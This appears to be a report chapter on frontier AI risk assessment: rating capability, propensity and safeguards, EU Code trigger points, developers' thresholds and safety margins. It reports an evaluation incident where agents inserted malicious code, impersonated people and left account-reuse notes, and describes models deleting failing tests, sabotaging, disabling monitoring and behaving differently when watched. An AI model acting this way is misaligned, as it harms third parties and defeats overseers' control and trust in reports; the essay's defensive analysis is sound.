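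Persistence, which has no separate entry in Appendix 1.3, is how long a process continues, for example through stored memory or scheduled runs. It matters because small effects can accumulate and a system can revise its approach after each attempt. An agent that tries one password and stops is much less of a threat than one that tries a few every night for a year. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that persistence requires no desire for self-preservation. Persistence alone doesn't measure danger, since a single brief action can have permanent effects.

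They write the potential of such a system to cause major effects as g(C, A, X, P, S), with one letter for each attribute. To describe the risk from misaligned behaviour, they add terms for how far the system departs from its intended goals and how weak its safeguards are. They specify neither the function nor a scale for any of the terms, so the formula only lists the relevant factors and cannot show whether a system with high access and low persistence is more dangerous than one with low access and high persistence.

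In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) tries to quantify persistence. He rates systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, once for when a user has given them a task and once for when they are idle. The coding agent Claude Code averaged 2.29 when active and 0.57 when idle, and all its idle activity came from schedules that users had set. If that is typical, users can limit an agent's persistence by changing its settings. But Presgraves did all the ratings alone, mostly from public documentation, and he developed the system that scored highest.

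### Safeguards and the setting of use

An assessor can rate a model's risk before safeguards, as if anyone could use it without filters or refusals, and again with safeguards in place. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a model for help with a weapon and a filter stops 99% of them, so ten get an answer. Then someone publishes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards, and the filter stops only half. Fifty times as many people, 500, now get an answer, although the model and its risk before safeguards haven't changed.

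A large gap between the two ratings shows that much depends on the safeguards. The more a provider relies on safeguards to judge a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly the European Commission expects it to test them. The tests have to cover how well the safeguards work, whether anyone has got around or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

Refusal training complicates the comparison because it changes the model itself. Testers can estimate the risk before safeguards by using a "helpful-only" version, which complies with harmful requests. Assessors could also count refusal training twice, by giving a model a good propensity rating because it refuses to help attackers and a good safeguard rating because it was trained to refuse.

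The risk a model poses also depends on where it is used. A model that misreads one document in 10,000 would be a minor nuisance in a film recommendation service, but a hospital system with the same error rate that checks a million prescriptions a year would misread 100 of them. Toh and Jain rate the setting separately and call for stricter access rules in fields such as biological design, aviation and critical infrastructure.

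### Four test cases

A model that can break into computers as well as a professional hacker, but runs on an isolated machine and can only exchange text with one researcher, has high capability and almost no affordances. It cannot attack anything directly. The researcher could still copy code it writes and run it elsewhere, and an attacker who wants a weapons recipe might need only text. Isolation therefore reduces the risk of the model acting on its own much more than the risk of misuse.

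A company might give a much weaker model full control of its payments. Tests for hacking or weapons knowledge would find nothing worrying, yet the model could misread an invoice and send a fraudster a large sum. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the freedom people give a system from how reliably it uses that freedom, and this model has more freedom than its reliability justifies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people have less opportunity to step in before an agent's failure causes harm, because agents act autonomously. A payment limit or a second approval would probably help more than any further test of the model's knowledge.

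Propensity matters most for a model that can do harm but has never been observed doing it. Suppose a coding model could sabotage the software it writes but has not done so in 1,000 independent tests. If its true rate of sabotage were 0.3%, it would have about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000, so evaluators cannot confidently rule out that rate. At that rate, a model doing a million tasks a day would commit about 3,000 acts of sabotage daily. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is doubtful for models that can tell when they are being tested.

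Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, lets other people remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from Llama 2-Chat, a large Meta model, for under $200 of computing. Anyone with a copy can also connect it to tools or combine it with other models. The developer can no longer monitor these copies, update them or cut off access, so tests of the original are weak evidence of how the copies behave. The risk of misuse with safeguards is then close to the risk without them. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more durable because it limits what the model learns, although someone could still train a copy on that material later.

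### Whether capability alone is enough

Rating all these attributes takes a lot of work, and one could reasonably argue for rating only capability. A model cannot cause severe harm, or help someone else cause it, unless it is capable of doing so. Its other attributes can change suddenly through a jailbreak, a new tool or a theft, so a careful assessor should assume the worst about them. Assessors also know how to measure capability better than any other attribute of the model.

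The claim that harm requires ability is convincing for weapons. If a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen even after thorough elicitation, its propensities hardly matter for that risk. But the claim is wrong for accidents, where the harm comes from a lack of ability, as the payments example shows. Capability also depends partly on affordances, so a model that fails a test without tools may pass once it has a search engine and permission to run code.

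Rating a model on capability alone and assuming the worst about everything else is sensible when the weights are public or easy to steal. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, this approach ignores useful information. Suppose one model disables its monitoring in 1 task out of 100, while an equally capable one has never done so in 100,000 tasks. Both would get the same capability rating, and better safeguards would not improve it. A model's tendencies are central to loss of control, where nobody asks for the harm, and matter less for misuse, where the user supplies the bad intention.

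The claim about measurement is the strongest of the three. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides definitions and rating guides for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power and Machiavellianism. One language model generated 8,376 questions and labelled each with the range of levels, on a scale from −3 to +3, at which an agent would answer correctly. A second language model, which did not see the labels, chose exactly the same range for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. That may be good enough for a rough profile, but an error of one level could easily put a model on the wrong side of a pass mark.

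Even imperfect measures of propensity can improve predictions of how a model will perform. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted which questions language models would answer correctly, first using only the abilities each question required and then adding the relevant propensities. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On benchmarks that were not in the predictor's training data, adding propensities raised the score by an average of 0.019, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. On benchmarks that were in the training data, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The benchmarks consisted of ordinary exam and reasoning questions. The team expects propensities to matter more for agents working on long tasks but has not yet tested this.

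Propensity is hard to measure, which is a good reason to treat reassuring results with caution but not to leave the dimension out. Capability tests have a similar weakness, since poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. The EU Code requires providers to base their risk levels on capabilities and allows them to add propensities. A low capability rating can justify ending an assessment of weapons risk early. If the rating is high, the assessor still has to find out what the model tends to do, what it can access and whether its safeguards work.

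## How assessment is tied to the stages of development

A model and its surroundings keep changing, so a framework with several ratings needs a rule for when an assessor must redo them.

Early frameworks rarely tied assessment to stages of development. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) mapped 16 AI risk assessment frameworks. Nine specified stages of development, but only one organised its assessment by stage. Twelve AI companies had since published their own policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted that every policy in its original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds. Under such a threshold, duties begin when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, whatever stage it has reached, so the developer still has to decide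 when to check for that ability.

### Trigger points and the full assessment

Under the EU Code, providers run light evaluations at many trigger points in a model's life and a full assessment at a few fixed moments.

A trigger point is an event, date or amount of computing power at which the provider must assess the model again. Each provider chooses its own trigger points and must describe and justify them in its safety framework. The European Commission lists six things that can define a trigger point. The examples in this table are invented.

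| Basis | Possible trigger point | What may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three months since the last test | Test methods and attackers' techniques |
| Training compute | Each doubling of compute since the last test | Capability |
| Development stage | End of pre-training | Capability and propensity |
| User access | The first 100 employees can use the model | Exposure to misuse |
| Inference compute | The model may work ten times longer on each question | Capability |
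| Affordances | The model may now run code | What the model can affect |

Inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers, belongs on the list because more of it can make the same trained network more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that raising the usual cap on compute in tests of AI agents changed the agents' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve.

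Evaluations at trigger points can be as simple as an automated set of questions and don't have to meet the quality standards for a full assessment. If the results are worrying or a serious incident occurs, the provider widens or deepens the assessment, or goes straight to a full one.

Because providers choose the spacing between tests, two of them can follow the same rule and leave very different gaps. Suppose two companies each train a model with 10^26 operations and first test it at 10^25. One then tests at every doubling of compute and the other at every quadrupling. The first company's longest gap, from 4 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25, covers 40% of the training run. The second company's last test before the end is at 4 × 10^25, so it runs no tests during the final 60% of training.

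The full assessment has four steps:

1. The provider identifies the risks that could stem from the model and writes scenarios for each.
2. It analyses each risk and estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria from its framework and a safety margin.
4. If they aren't acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again from step 1.

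Providers must complete this process before they place a model on the market, and again after certain later events. They can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies. This saves work, but someone has to judge, for example, whether a pathogen test done on an earlier version still applies to the current one.

The second step draws on evidence that becomes available at different times. During planning, a provider can gather literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and market analyses of rival models, since none of these require a finished model. It can also begin to model how harm might occur. Question sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, need a trained model. So do human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help.

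A provider can state the final estimate as a probability distribution, a cell in a matrix such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a single word such as "moderate". Words can hide a change between stages. If the estimated chance of a harm quadruples from 1% at planning to 4% at release, a provider could still call both figures "unlikely".

### Monitoring and the events that reopen an assessment

After release, the provider monitors the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. It can use user feedback, incident forms, rewards for people who report flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware. The provider also gives independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The European Commission allows an exception for models that are about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already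 passed.

When a provider explains why it considers a model's risks acceptable, it must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. This makes later reassessment easier to enforce. For example, the provider might write that its argument depends on a filter stopping at least 95% of weapons requests. If a new jailbreak lowers that figure to 80%, the provider has already committed to reassessing the risks.

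Several other events reopen the assessment:

- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People use the model in materially different ways or build it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one.
- New findings cast doubt on the original tests, or much better test methods appear.

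Under the third of these, an accident with a competitor's model can oblige a provider to reassess its own.

If the provider plans to change the model, it has to finish the reassessment before customers get the new version. If an outside event, such as an incident, prompts the reassessment, the provider has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of it. The difference makes sense because a provider can't know in advance when someone will find a jailbreak, but a model with weakened safeguards may stay on sale in the meantime. A provider that finds the risk unacceptable has to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

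Providers also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, it qualifies as similarly safe, or a more capable model will replace it within a month. They review the framework itself at least every 12 months after release.

### Work that can come before training

Campos and colleagues propose doing much of the assessment earlier. Before the final training run, a developer would model the risks and decide how much risk to tolerate. It would then set thresholds in pairs, one for a measurable sign of danger and one for how well safeguards must work if that sign appears. For hacking, the developer might decide that a model able to complete a certain share of break-in tasks may operate only if monitoring catches a certain share of misuse. The developer would also use scaling laws, which relate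 computing power to performance, to predict which safeguards the model will need.

During training and before release, the developer measures the signs of danger, and red-teamers search for dangers that nobody has listed.

Campos and colleagues present this order mainly as a way to avoid delays once training is under way. It also means that a company sets its thresholds before it has test results to fit them to. Once it has paid for a large training run, it has a strong incentive to conclude that the result is acceptable. The EU Code is looser. A provider must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. Training may be well advanced by then, depending on when the provider gives notice.

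An early plan can be wrong about where the danger will come from. Campos and colleagues give the example of a model that can read very long documents. It might help with a biological weapon by using papers a user supplies, even if it learned little dangerous biology in training. A plan that only measured what the model had memorised would miss this, and the developer would have to revise its risk model as well as its test results. Red-teaming late in the process therefore can't simply confirm the thresholds set at the start.

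### What assessors can know at each stage

The two approaches agree that each stage offers different evidence. The table applies this to the six stages of a model's life.

| Stage | Evidence available | Not yet knowable | Open decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Forecasts, results from earlier models, incident records | What this model will be able to do and how it will behave | Whether to train it, at what size and on what data |
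| Training | Light tests of unfinished versions | The effect of later training and of tools | Whether to continue, change the data or tighten security |
| Internal use | Thorough tests, records of staff use | How outsiders will use or attack it | Who inside the company may use it, and with what permissions |
| Release | Full assessment, outside testers' findings | Unforeseen uses, future jailbreaks | Whether to release it, to whom and in what form |
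| Operation | Usage data, incidents, near misses | Slow or unreported harm | Whether to update, restrict or withdraw it |
| Retirement | The record of its use | Whether stolen or downloaded copies survive | Whether to keep or delete the weights |

Developers have the most options early in development, when they know the least about what the model will be able to do. They can easily leave dangerous biology out of the training data before training, but removing it afterwards may require a new training run. They therefore have to decide before anyone can measure what the model has learned. Even a good early decision can later lose its effect. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of openly available protein models was effective and selective, but that the effect wouldn't necessarily survive further training by someone else.

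Under the Code, a provider that withdraws a model must still keep the weights secure until it publishes or securely deletes them. While the weights remain on its servers, someone could steal the model, and staff could still use it.

### One model from plan to update

Suppose a company plans a general-purpose model called Heron. Its assessors separately rate how much the model could help a novice with dangerous biology, how often it tries to get around restrictions, what its environment lets it do, and how well its safeguards work.

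| Stage | Capability | Propensity to get round restrictions | Affordances | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Medium (forecast) | Unknown | None yet | None yet |
| Training | High (provisional) | Unknown | Low | None yet |
| Internal use | High | Medium | High | Weak |
| Release | High | Medium | Low | Strong |
| Update | Very high | Medium (provisional) | Medium | Moderate |

At the planning stage, the assessors extrapolate from the company's previous model and expect Heron to answer 30% of a set of difficult biology questions. The company has set a trigger point halfway through training. Heron scores 45% on an automated test when it reaches that point. The assessors provisionally raise the capability rating and ask biologists to examine the answers. The company decides to continue but tightens security around the weights, because a stolen model would now be more dangerous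 than the company had planned for.

Once training ends, engineers connect Heron to the company's code and let it run programs, which raises its affordances from low to high. They use a version without content filters, so the safeguards rating is weak. This stage also provides the first real evidence about propensity. In 2,000 monitored coding tasks, Heron deletes a failing test 12 times instead of fixing the fault, a rate of 0.6%. The deletions do little damage, but they show that the model sometimes works around an obstacle in a way its users wouldn't want.

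The company trains Heron to stop doing this, and the rate falls to 0.1%. The assessors keep the rating at medium because Heron may have learned to recognise monitored tasks. For the public release, the company offers Heron only through a chat window and adds a filter that blocks 98% of testers' weapons requests. These measures reduce Heron's affordances and improve its safeguards, but its capability rating does not change.

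Four months later, the company wants to add web search and let Heron reason for ten times as long. The weights are identical, but Heron now completes 60% of a set of laboratory planning tasks, up from 40%. The filter is less effective because users can spread a request over several harmless-looking searches. It now stops 90% of weapons requests, so five times as many get through as before. Under the EU Code, the company has to finish a new full assessment before it offers the update. It can reuse its attack scenarios and literature review but needs new results for capability and for the filter. Testing search and longer reasoning separately would show whether the company could safely release one without the other.

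In this example, Heron had the most access and the weakest safeguards before any customer could use it. An assessor who looked only at the release version would have evaluated a safer system than the one the company had been running for months.

### Release as a checkpoint

The literature on AI risk long suggested that release was the most important time to look for risks. In the MIT catalogue, Slattery and colleagues classified 65% of the risks as arising after deployment and only 10% before it. The rest had no clear timing in their original sources. With only these two categories, it is unclear where to classify harm from a model that staff already use but customers don't.

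The UK's AISI now puts more weight on the earlier stages. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, with "risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". This is a judgement about recent months, based on three years of testing and research, and AISI gives no count of risks. The judgement could be right even if most kinds of risk still arise after deployment, because a few serious ones may now begin earlier.

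There is still a good case for a single check at release. The number of people who can misuse a model may go from hundreds to millions in a day, and a developer that publishes the weights can't take them back. Regulators can also see a release much more easily than a change in internal permissions. If a developer could run only one full assessment, the best time to look for misuse by outsiders would probably be just before release.

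Assessment tied to a model's release comes too late for loss of control. A developer may already use its newest model to write code, run experiments and test other models, so a fault could spread into the safeguards of later models before the public hears of the first one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. Through such an interface, evaluators can see the model's answers but not the permissions that the company's own agents hold. GovAI wants evaluators to examine three things that can change without a release: how developers monitor their internal agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and how well the models are aligned.

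Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in regulation, including controls on internal deployment and training, and safety evidence before release.

The EU Code covers internal use only in part. Its definition of "use" includes the provider's own use, and a provider may continue to develop or use a model only if the risks are acceptable. But the only fixed deadline for a first full assessment is when the model goes on the market. The report to the EU's AI Office, which must describe how the company has used the model, is also due by then. A company might therefore use a model internally for a year before release with only light evaluations. A full assessment before staff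 give a model broad permissions would close most of this gap.

### When the test itself does harm

Testing before release can create risks too, as AISI discovered in July 2026. It was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, using 122 runs across seven models. The testers gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities.

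AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. The activity lasted from 25 July to 28 July, when a general security alert flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world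 harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The circumstances of these runs limit how far the findings generalise. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. Customers also don't get these models with both internet access and the filters off.

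The problem extends beyond one laboratory's mistake. To find the upper limit of a dangerous capability, testers remove the model's safeguards and give it tools, which puts it close to its most dangerous configuration. The risk can therefore be higher during testing than after release, and an assessor who considers only the period after release will miss the testing risk.

The incident is also an example of a missed trigger point. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. If AISI had been required to reassess the risks of the test environment for each new generation of models, it would at least have reconsidered internet access before July.

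AISI then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet controls, adding real-time monitoring of tests, and redesigning tests. In a later analysis of the models' behaviour, AISI (2026) said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

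Simulation is one way to keep measuring the danger without exposing anyone to it. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of the same general kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. But a model may notice that the people in a simulation aren't real and behave differently.

### Continuous estimation and its cost

If risk can appear during planning, testing or internal use, perhaps assessors should assess it continuously rather than by stage. They would keep a current estimate for every rating and revise it whenever new evidence arrived. The EU Code already calls for providers to assess risks "continuously", but in practice this means evaluations at trigger points and monitoring after release.

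The boundaries between the six stages are not sharp. Staff may use one version of a model while another is still in training, and a released model may receive an update every few weeks. Ratings also go out of date quickly. According to AISI, the length of the tasks that leading models can complete unaided in one set of cyber tests has been doubling every few months, and the pace has increased. A six-month-old report may be a poor guide to the model a developer is using internally today.

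Continuous estimation also uses evidence that a stage-based assessment would leave unused in the logs. The coding model in the earlier example passed 1,000 sabotage tests but could still have had a sabotage rate of 0.3%, because n clean checks leave an upper limit of roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. If the company then reviews 100,000 tasks from internal use and finds no sabotage, the limit falls to 0.003%, and it would be wasteful to wait for the next stage before recording this.

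However, evidence from an old version may not apply to a new one. Suppose a company reviews 8,000 tasks a month and updates the model every month. If it has to restart the count with each update, the limit never falls below about 0.04%.

Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. Suppose a test wrongly signals danger 1% of the time and its errors are independent. A company that runs it four times a year has a 4% chance of at least one false alarm that year, while one that runs it daily has a 97% chance and should expect three or four. A company could demand stronger evidence before reacting, but then it would miss more real problems or notice them later.

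The best tests are too slow to run every day. A human uplift study needs volunteers and supervision, and expert red-teamers can't start again after each small update. A continuous estimate would therefore depend heavily on automated tests, which may be the least informative about real attacks. AISI has published a tool called optstop that helps a little by continuing an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stopping it where the estimate is precise enough. This reduces computing costs but doesn't speed up studies with human volunteers.

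The most serious drawback of an estimate that changes every day may be that no one ever has to make a decision. If a rating drifts from 2% to 3% and then to 4%, a manager may never have to stop the project or sign a document accepting the risk. GovAI recommends continuous outside assessment, along with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating concerns. Developers could likewise update their estimates continuously and still require a formal decision before steps that are hard to undo, such as giving internal agents broad permissions or publishing a model's weights.

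## Levels and thresholds that turn measurements into duties

A developer needs to know which ratings should stop it from giving its agents broad permissions or publishing a model's weights. In most frameworks, the developer sets a threshold on a dimension and lists the safeguards it will have in place for any model above that threshold. The band above the threshold is called a level, or tier. For example, a company might set a threshold at the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and promise strong filters and tight security for any model above it.

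Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such schemes, and all three have revised them since the start of 2025.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. For each, the company lists the safeguards it plans for itself and, separately, the case for safety that it thinks every leading developer should be able to make. Version 3.4 dates from 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

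| Threshold | What crosses it | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Keep today's filters, vetted access, bug bounties and security at least as strong | Strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
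| New chemical or biological weapons | AI that can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend the same protections to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND level 4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI with heavy responsibilities and sensitive access that could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe | Report on capabilities, propensities, monitoring and overall risk | Strong argument that AI systems won't commit such sabotage |
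| Automated research and development (R&D) | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, outside review | Strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

RAND, a US research organisation, grades the protection of model weights on a scale from 1 to 5.

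The misalignment threshold depends on a model's affordances as well as its capability. A model could cross it without further training if staff came to rely on it and gave it access to sensitive systems. The doubling test extends beyond a single model to a company's pace of progress across several. Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of normal progress in one. If the effective scale of training normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled pace means 81-fold growth in a year, because the two ninefold increases multiply.

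Anthropic expects to carry out the column of safeguards in its own plan whatever its rivals do, but writes of the second column, its recommendations for the industry, that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, those others would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe.

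Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the R&D threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match their safety before proceeding. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but a firm promise would be most useful in a close race.

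Some duties apply regardless of release. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated R&D than those it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In its April 2025 update, OpenAI defined a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI will not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans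 a release. The framework lists five other areas for research, including nuclear and radiological risks and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach.

A word like "sufficiently" is open to interpretation. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 text isn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that the safeguards work. It adds that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

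Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two kinds of level. Critical capability levels mark the threats that Google DeepMind (2025) says warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added tracked capability levels below them in certain domains. A model at a tracked level already gets an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Version 3.1 also raises the security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

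The choice of domains matters as much as the wording. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have levels for cyberattacks, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about hacking. If a new Anthropic model could break into well-defended networks unaided, the company would have to rely mainly on its other policies. The companies also differ on manipulation. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in April 2025 and now handles it through usage rules and investigations. Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation five months later.

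### What the EU Code requires of a tier

Under Measure 4.1 of the EU Code, a provider has to define tiers for each of the four risks it must always consider: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For other systemic risks it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The European Commission sets three conditions for tiers:

- They are defined by the model's capabilities, although the provider may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures.
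- They are measurable.
- At least one tier lies above anything the model has reached.

Under the last condition, a provider whose model passes the top tier has to define a higher one and describe, at least broadly, the safeguards that would go with it. The provider also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

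Whether a model can "significantly help" a novice, as in Anthropic's first threshold, can be measured only once someone chooses a test, a comparison group and a score. Two providers could adopt the same wording and choose tests that differ greatly in difficulty.

OpenAI's voluntary framework leaves out manipulation, and Anthropic's has no threshold for manipulation or cyber offence, so neither can satisfy Measure 4.1 on its own. OpenAI published a separate governance framework in May 2026 for its duties in California and the EU, and Anthropic likewise uses other documents to handle legal requirements that go beyond its policy.

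Once the tiers exist, the provider explains how it uses them to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this keeps both acceptable. The Code lets the provider proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but the provider writes the criteria itself, so the rule is only as strict as those criteria and the AI Office's scrutiny of them.

### A safety margin in numbers

A provider must also leave a safety margin to allow for changes in the model after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment, and the possibility that attackers get around safeguards.

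At its release, the invented model Heron completed 40% of a set of laboratory planning tasks. Suppose the set has 200 tasks and the company's threshold is 60%. Heron seems to have 20 points to spare, but the company then adds its allowances:

| Step | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Measured score | 40 |
| Chance error in a test of 200 tasks | +6 |
| Abilities the testers failed to draw out | +9 |
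| Improvement expected before the next assessment | +7 |
| Adjusted score | 62 |

For the chance allowance, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 3.5 points, and multiplying it by 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% limit of just under 6 points. The other two allowances come from experience. Perhaps outsiders with better prompts raised the scores of the company's earlier models by up to 9 points, and new tools typically added 7 points between assessments. With these allowances, Heron is over the threshold, so the company has to apply the safeguards for the higher tier.

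The result depends on how the company combines the allowances. Better prompts and new tools almost always raise a score, so it would be wrong to treat the allowances as independent errors that are equally likely to raise or lower it. Doing so, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, would give a margin of about 13 points and an adjusted score of 53, and Heron would pass. The Code sets no formula, so a provider could choose one that favors its model unless someone checks the calculation.

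A wide margin has a drawback too, since it puts some harmless models under filters that also block legitimate researchers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes matching the margin to the measurement error in each domain and making it larger at higher tiers. The memo came out of an expert meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened.

Models need reassessment even when the margin is generous. When Heron's developer later added web search and longer reasoning, the score rose by 20 points, almost three times the allowance for improvement.

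Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one domain hadn't been designed to establish that buffer, and that current techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence. It replaced the number with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect results. Anthropic's difficulty was real, but poor predictions are a reason for a larger buffer. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often omit safety margins when they apply their thresholds.

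### Thresholds on risk itself

All these schemes are based mainly on what a model can do. A threshold can instead limit the probability of a stated harm, as is normal in older industries. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

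The Oxford meeting recommended something similar for AI where the data allow it. Caputo and colleagues define risk tiers by expected harm, which combines probability and severity. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable, while for a fairly insignificant harm the figures might be 85% and 95%.

Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people. Its analysts estimate that 20 groups a year seek the model's help, that the model's filter lets 1 in 100 of them through, and that the help raises a group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. The risk is 20 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. A filter that let only 1 in 200 through would bring the risk down to the limit.

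A capability threshold can't support this calculation, because the model's ability is the same with either filter. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers find it harder to justify or calibrate a safeguard that isn't tied to a particular harm scenario. With a limit on risk, a developer can choose the cheapest combination of safeguards that meets the limit. Caputo and colleagues call this a risk budget. They also consider having a regulator require certain safeguards regardless of cost, which may be better while the science is immature or if the regulator doesn't trust companies to balance cost against risk.

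The case for capability thresholds is that capabilities are easier to measure than risk. Each of the three inputs above is partly a guess. If all three were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the true risk could be anywhere from about 1 in 135,000 to 1 in 185, a range that easily includes the limit of 1 in 10,000. A developer eager to release could get the answer it wanted by adjusting each guess slightly. An outsider can rerun a capability test much more easily than check an estimate of how many terrorist groups will attempt an attack next year.

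Caputo and colleagues accept much of this. They would start with cybersecurity, where companies already report incidents and where small AI-assisted attacks will probably appear before large ones. Where numbers aren't possible, they would define tiers by scenarios, with the full harm as the top tier and partial versions below it, and they would use capability tiers only as a last resort. For loss of control, tiers based on partial harm seem too slow, since the first visible harm might come when intervening is already difficult.

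A sensible compromise is to use risk estimates to choose the capability threshold and its safeguards, then use tests to check whether a model has crossed the threshold. The developer would have to state what harm the threshold is meant to prevent, but its daily decisions wouldn't depend on an estimate that could be off by a factor of several hundred.

### A model just below every threshold

A model that falls slightly short of the thresholds for biology, hacking, manipulation and autonomy triggers no extra duties if each threshold applies separately. Yet a model that is almost an expert hacker and can almost work unsupervised may be more dangerous than one that is over the hacking threshold but needs constant help.

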